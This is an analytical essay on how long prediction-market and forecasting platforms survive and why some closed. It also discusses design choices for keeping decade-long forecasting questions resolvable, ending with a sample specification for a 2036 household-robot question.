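| Platform | Years | Type | Status or main cause of closure |
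|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa Electronic Markets | 1988– | Real money, academic | Running |
| Foresight Exchange | 1994–? | Play money | Last evidence of activity in 2008 |
| Intrade | 2001–2013 | Real money, company | Missing customer money, after losing its American users |
| Long Bets | 2002– | Charity wagers | Running |
| HedgeStreet | 2004– | Real money, licensed company | Running under its third name, Crypto.com |
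| Inkling Markets | 2006–c. 2015 | Play money | Founders moved to a new forecasting business |
| iPredict | 2008–2015 | Real money, academic | Cost of identity checks |
| Hubdub | 2008–2010 | Play money | No income |
| SciCast | 2013–2015 | Play money | Government funding ended |
| PredictIt | 2014– | Real money, academic | Running after a court case |
| Metaculus | 2015– | Scores | Running |
| Good Judgment Open | 2015– | Scores | Open in 2025, probably still running |
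| Augur | 2018–c. 2025 | Real money, blockchain | Users left; a revival is under way |
| Replication Markets | 2019–2021 | Play money with prizes | Project ended |
| Veil | 2019 | Real money, blockchain | Too few traders |
| CSET-Foretell | 2020– | Scores | Running under its third host, RAND |
| Kalshi | 2020– | Real money, licensed company | Running |
| Polymarket | 2020– | Real money, blockchain | Running |
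| Manifold | 2021– | Play money | Running |

Most of the lesser-known sites ran out of money or people. Hubdub's Scottish founders let users bet play money on the news. One of them, Nigel Eccles, told Sports Business Daily (2012) that after 16 months "we had pretty much failed", and that they wanted another idea to show their investors. They came up with FanDuel, a fantasy-sports company. SciCast, a George Mason University site for questions about science and technology, depended on funding from the American intelligence agencies' research arm. Inkling Markets sold prediction-market software to companies and ran a free public site alongside it. Veil, an easier-to-use website built on Augur, lasted about six months.

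Replication Markets asked forecasters which scientific findings would hold up if the experiment were repeated. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, cites it as an example of a project that ended when its main person moved on. Forecasting pays badly, so people tend to leave as their ordinary careers advance.

Regulation was a major factor in only two of the eight closures, Intrade's and iPredict's. Labeling a closure's "main cause" involves some judgment, especially for Intrade.

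### Closure rates

Twelve of the nineteen platforms opened at least ten years ago, and eight of those lasted ten years. This count leaves out the seven newer platforms, so a yearly closure rate, the number of closures divided by the total years the platforms operated, uses more of the evidence. For this rate, the Foresight Exchange's years run only to 2008 and Good Judgment Open's to 2025, the last years with evidence of activity, and Veil counts as one year.

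| Type | Platforms | Years of operation | Closures | Closures per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real money, academic | 3 | 57 | 1 | 1.8% |
| Real money, company | 3 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Real money, blockchain | 3 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| Play money or scores | 9 | 61 | 4 | 6.6% |
| Charity wagers | 1 | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 19 | 196 | 8 | 4.1% |

At a closure rate of 4.1% a year, a platform has a 66% chance of lasting ten years. That is slightly better than the 56% to 60% for listed companies, but with only eight closures, the difference could easily be luck. The true closure rate could plausibly be between 1.8% and 8%, which would put the chance of lasting ten years between 84% and 43%. Without Iowa's 38 years, the rate is 5.1%, about the same as for listed companies.

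The closure rates for individual platform types are even less reliable. Long Bets has never closed, but a platform with a 10% yearly risk of closing would survive 24 years about 8% of the time.

Four of the eight platforms that closed did so within two years of opening. The closure rate was 7.7% a year in the platforms' first three years and 2.8% a year afterwards. At the later rate, a platform that has lasted three years would have about a 75% chance of lasting another ten. Daepp and colleagues found no such higher early risk among listed firms, but those firms had already grown large enough to sell shares.

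These figures are probably too optimistic because they leave out forgotten sites. A play-money site that closed after a few months leaves little trace, while people still write about Iowa. Adding six such sites that each lasted two years would raise the overall closure rate to 6.7% and lower the ten-year survival chance to 50%. The table also omits betting exchanges such as Betfair, which opened in 2000, and including them would lower the closure rate. The survivors' records are also incomplete, because any of them could still close.

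A regulator or a change of rules can also disrupt a platform's open questions without closing the platform, as happened at Polymarket and PredictIt in 2022 and Manifold in 2024. Counting these three events along with the closures gives a rate of 5.6% a year, or a 56% chance that a platform goes ten years without a closure or disruption.

### Small stakes, academic hosts and licenses

Iowa is the best evidence that small stakes and an academic host help a platform last. The market costs little to run and gives regulators little reason to intervene. PredictIt began with a similar arrangement but nearly closed after a company took over most of the work. iPredict also had a university's backing, but it closed because identity checks cost too much for a site of its size. SciCast's university didn't keep it going after the funding ended. Low running costs therefore seem to have helped more than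 the university connection.

Full licenses have held up so far. HedgeStreet's has lasted 22 years and Kalshi's six, and LedgerX kept its customers' money safe when its owner, FTX, went bankrupt. But 28 combined years without a closure is limited evidence, because even with a 10% yearly risk of closure, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

The license also protects the exchange better than it protects any one contract. Nadex, as HedgeStreet was then called, and Kalshi both kept operating after the CFTC barred their election contracts. A holder of a 2036 contract could lose it in the same way, even if the exchange stayed in business.

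### Customers' money, interest and endowments

The clearest lesson from the cases is that platforms should keep customers' money separate from their own. Intrade froze everyone's accounts, while iPredict and Polymarket could pay people back when contracts ended early. But separate accounts would not have kept any question open.

Interest on collateral has less to do with survival, and no platform in the table closed for lack of it, but it can pay for upkeep. If an exchange held $1 million of collateral earning 4% and kept a quarter of a percentage point, it would have $2,500 a year, or $25,000 over ten years, to spend on resolving the question. Long Bets keeps a larger share, half the growth, which gives the foundation an income that doesn't depend on attracting new users.

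Prepaid stakes also let a Long Bet outlast the bettors' interest in it. The effect of prepaid prizes is harder to judge, because the FTX Future Fund's accuracy prizes covered only the first three years of Metaculus's century-long questions. Year-by-year grants are even less secure, as SciCast found. An endowment would be safer if a separate trustee held it, because a donor's bankruptcy can lead to demands for the return of the money.

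### Open code, exported data and a rule for closing

Augur is the only platform in the table that outsiders have revived from its original code. It lost its users even though the code survived, and the revival has tested the dispute system rather than restored people's old questions. Nobody has yet needed to rebuild Metaculus from its published code.

Exporting the data would help a ten-year question more. With a dated copy of every forecast and the resolution criteria, anyone could work out the scores in 2036 even if the platform had closed in 2031. Polymarket already provides part of this record, because every trade is public on a blockchain.

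Too few platforms have written rules for closure, given how often platforms have needed them. Intrade announced its settlement terms on the night it stopped trading, and PredictIt had none ready when CFTC staff set a deadline for it to close. Licensed exchanges must plan for closure, but their plans can end contracts early.

A good rule would fix the payout price in advance. Suppose a contract trades at 60 cents for months, then falls to 40 cents as holders rush to sell after a closure notice. If the rule pays the average price over the 90 days before the notice, holders receive 60 cents and have no reason to rush. The rule would cost an exchange almost nothing to adopt, but none of the closures in the table happened under a similar one.

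### Successors and resolution councils

A named successor can settle a question if its first resolver is gone. Kurzweil and Kapor's rules name the Long Now Foundation as the replacement for either man. CSET-Foretell's hosts found successors without naming them beforehand, which worked twice but depended on somebody wanting the site. On Manifold, RemNi named no successor and left 34 markets for moderators to sort out.

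Some platforms' own rules make it hard to resolve questions after the platform closes. Metaculus' *Question Writing* reserves resolution to the site's administrators, so if Metaculus closed, nobody would have the authority to resolve its questions. A successor who takes over only when the site closes would avoid conflict with this rule.

The successor could be a standing council that serves many platforms. In 2019 Parallel Forecast, a small company, set up a volunteer AI Forecasting Resolution Council. It planned to start with at least five people with technical backgrounds in AI, from different organizations, who would vote on a batch of questions about once a quarter. A majority would decide each question, and the verdicts would go into a public file to guide later cases.

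The council was meant to help with questions that fail because nobody runs the test. The example given was a forecast, made in 2000, that a program would teach itself to play superhuman Othello by 2020. AI systems could probably have done it by then, but if nobody built one, the forecast would be wrong on a strict reading. A council could instead decide whether somebody could have built one with 2020 technology. Such a council would have spared Metaculus much of its trouble with the Loebner Prize.

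Forecasters would have to guess the council's views, as with any judge. The council would also have to last. The organizers expected each member to spend five to nine hours on a batch, for a token payment. Over ten years of quarterly batches, that comes to between 200 and 360 hours each. The organizers planned a first round of about a year, so the council would have needed nine renewals to judge a ten-year question.

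AI systems could take over settling routine questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions and settle them a few months later. A person checked a random sample of 100 and found four mistakes. Checking took 13 minutes a question, close to Metaculus's 15-minute limit.

Three of the 100 questions should have been voided because their data was unavailable, in one case because a government shutdown stopped data collection. The AI system caught only one of the three. One of its models tended to trust search results without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. The questions ran for about three months at most, but if 1% of questions lost their source every quarter, a third would lose it within ten years. An AI resolver should therefore have to show its sources to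 a person before voiding or settling a long-running question.

### Chains of shorter questions

A platform that asks whether something will happen by 2036 can also ask in 2026 what its forecasters will say in 2031, so that people don't wait ten years for their first score. Suppose there is a 40% chance that by 2031 the evidence will look strong and the crowd will say 80%, and a 60% chance that it will look weak and the crowd will say 30%. The best forecast today of the crowd's 2031 answer is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50%, which is also today's probability of the event itself. If the platform asks each year what the crowd will say a year later, people get ten scores instead of one, and they keep the first few if the platform closes in 2031.

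The weakness is that only the last link is resolved against the facts. If forecasters make the same mistake every year, they can score well by predicting it. Sempere adds that each link makes the question harder to understand and more expensive to run.

A platform can also ask about nearer events that would change people's minds about the distant one. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such events. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would shift their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then gave the probability of each event and said how their estimate of extinction risk would change if it happened or didn't.

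Events score well on this measure when they are both likely enough and important enough. If a forecaster puts the distant risk at 5%, an event with a 1% chance might raise that to 15%, while its absence would barely lower it. The average change is about 0.2 percentage points. An event with a 50% chance that moves the estimate to 7% or 3% produces an average change of 2 points, so it is ten times as informative.

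Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. One of the popular questions used the terms of Kurzweil and Kapor's bet and scored 0.27% of the maximum possible value. The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and a poor response to them, scored 6.34%.

These scores measure how much eight people expected to change their minds, not whether the change would be right, which nobody can check before 2100. The process was also expensive, with more than twenty interviews and 75 sets of criteria to write, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend it mainly for important, well-funded topics.

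### Predicting what others will say

Forecasters can also earn scores without a known outcome. In reciprocal scoring, two groups answer the same question, and each person's score depends on how well they predict the other group's typical answer. If people expect the other group to reason carefully from the evidence, their best strategy is to do the same. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes scores of this kind for long-range scenarios, where ordinary scoring is too slow.

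In a randomized test on questions with known answers, people under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored on outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with neither incentive. This is good evidence that the method works on short-term questions. AI is a harder case because forecasters have underestimated its progress year after year. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who noticed this in 2024 would have scored best by predicting that other forecasters would keep underestimating it.

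### The expert panel LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) combines several of these ideas. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys, which began in June 2025. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

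Each monthly survey has five or six questions, with dates from the end of 2025 to 2040. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy. The institute repeats some questions every year to see how the same people's views change.

LEAP has three ways to settle a question:

- It uses published data or commissioned research when this exists.
- If there is no such data, panelists estimate the true value on the date the question comes due.
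- For some future questions, it plans to score people by comparing their answers with other panelists' answers, and it is still testing methods for this.

The criteria for its question on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, also cover a missing source. The research group Epoch AI supplies the result, but if it has no credible report, the institute decides with advice from at least three experts in AI evaluation who are not on the panel.

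The institute also hopes to use near-term questions to judge forecasts about the distant future. If the most accurate forecasters on 2025 and 2027 questions share a view of 2040, readers could give that view more weight. Sempere doubts that skill carries over so easily, because "things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for next month but may be bad advice for the next decade. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that it won't happen within ten years. If it doesn't, a forecaster who said 0% every year will have a better record than one who correctly said 2%.

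Funding may run out before most of these dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes LEAP as a three-year project, and Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years, or about $535,000 a year. If every expert and superforecaster answered every survey, their pay alone would come to $738,000 a year. The panel has another donor and not everyone answers, but it must still exist in 2040 to estimate a value then. The number of experts completing the survey fell 23% after the first survey and 4% after the second. Even if the decline stayed at 4% a month, only about 61% would remain after a year without new recruits.

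In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026, so this long-range question has probably been answered already.

Questions about the panel's own future opinion caused more trouble. One question had panelists forecast what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had best matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that the expected share of panelists choosing a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario.

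Suppose a panelist believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Their best answer to the question is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 36%. The institute corrected its wording, but at least one panelist had also misread the question, so the 23% may mix several kinds of answer.

The institute asked the question this way so that it could score the forecasts. In 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true, but the panel's vote will be a number. titotal suggests also asking for the plain probability and leaving it unscored. That seems right, since it would show what the experts actually believe and add only one line to the survey.

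### Archives that grade old predictions

Some new projects grade predictions that nobody wrote as forecasting questions. *The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok 2026) describes a public database that uses AI to follow tens of thousands of predictions over decades and mark them right or wrong. It ranks people by a Wilson score, which rewards both accuracy and a larger number of predictions. At the usual 95% level, someone with 9 right out of 10 scores about 0.60, and someone with 80 right out of 100 scores 0.71. The database ranked Tabarrok first among individuals, but he advises taking the numbers "with a grain of salt" because the AI sometimes treats comments on current events as predictions. A simple count of hits also favors people who predict easy things.

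AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much smaller and more careful. By September it listed 11 well-known forecasts about AI and had settled five, one as a hit. Each entry gives its grading rule and links to archived copies of the evidence, and two other AI models check the verdict.

The ledger's entry on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton shows how much a verdict depends on the rule used to judge the prediction. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The ledger marks this as a miss, mainly because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That rule measures jobs, although Hinton's claim was about skill, and somebody wrote it years after the prediction, when the outcome was already visible. A forecasting platform writes its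 criteria before people forecast, and an archive can't supply them later. But an archive that held a closed platform's criteria and forecasts could resolve its remaining questions.

### A question for 2036

A question's specification can combine the design choices that these cases support, including a subject that will stay uncertain for years. Household robots are a good subject. In late 2025, a commenter under titotal's post noted that the Metaculus median for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, while an optimistic Morgan Stanley analyst expected one around 2035.

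| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Question | Will a robot that the American public can buy or rent pass the chore test below by November 30, 2036? |
| Opening and settlement | Opens December 15, 2026. The resolver publishes the answer by December 31, 2036. |
| Purpose | To find out whether robots can do ordinary housework in ordinary homes. |
| Test | Ten homes, drawn at random from volunteers, that the robot has never entered. In each, it tries ten chores drawn from a list of 40 published in 2026. It passes if it completes at least 80 of the 100 within twice the time a person takes, with no human help or remote control. |
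| Final test | In October 2036 the resolver rents the three best-selling models and tests them. If none is on sale, the answer is No. |
| Early Yes | Anyone can pay for an earlier test. A robot must pass twice in a row, in different homes. |
| Resolver | The host platform. If it has closed or declines, a university robotics lab that signed an agreement in 2026. If neither can act, three robotics experts whom the trustee appoints. |
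| Conflicts and reasons | Nobody who decides may hold a position on the question or work for a robot maker. They publish their reasons. |
| Money | A separate trustee holds the cost of the final test and the prizes in US Treasury bonds that mature in 2036. |
| Yearly links | Each December, forecasters also predict the median a year later. Prizes for these come due every year. |
| Record | The host sends the criteria, every forecast and the comments to two outside archives each month. |
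| Closure | The forecasts stop, the test still takes place, and the trustee publishes scores from the archived record. |
| Changes | None to the test after opening. |

The question belongs on a site that scores forecasters, because such a site needs no license and doesn't tie up traders' money. A licensed exchange could list a contract that settles on the same answer. That contract would need its own closure rule, such as settling at the 90-day average price, and would need to pay interest on collateral.

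The test has to limit the role of luck, which the silver Turing test did not. If each chore were an independent trial, a robot with a 75% chance of success on each chore would pass a single test about one time in seven. A maker that paid for five tests of that robot would have a 55% chance of at least one pass. Requiring two passes in a row would cut that robot's chance to about 2% for each pair of tests. A robot with an 85% chance of success on each chore would pass a single test more than nine times in ten. Real results would vary more than this, because one awkward kitchen could make several chores fail.

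Funding the test would take a modest sum. If it costs $60,000 at today's prices and inflation runs at 2.5% a year, it will cost about $77,000 in 2036. About $52,000 invested now in a bond yielding 4% would cover that, which is roughly what Metaculus offered in prizes for its spring bot tournament. The resolver would then be paid to do the job even if everyone has lost interest by 2036.

If the host has a 66% chance of lasting, the rate from the table, and the lab would step in 70% of the time when the host had gone, the chance that one of them runs the test is about 90%. If the trustee also has a 50% chance of finding three experts when both have failed, the chance that the test is run rises to 95%. The lab's 70% is a guess, and its director in 2036 may never have heard of the agreement, which is another reason to set the fee aside in advance.

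The criteria could still miss widespread use of household robots. Sempere points out that people often automate a job by changing it, as when a restaurant designs its menu around machines. Builders might start fitting kitchens for robots, and by 2036 robots could be doing the chores in millions of those homes while still failing in ordinary ones. The question would then resolve No, and the purpose line should not override that, because forecasters will have spent ten years predicting the written criteria.
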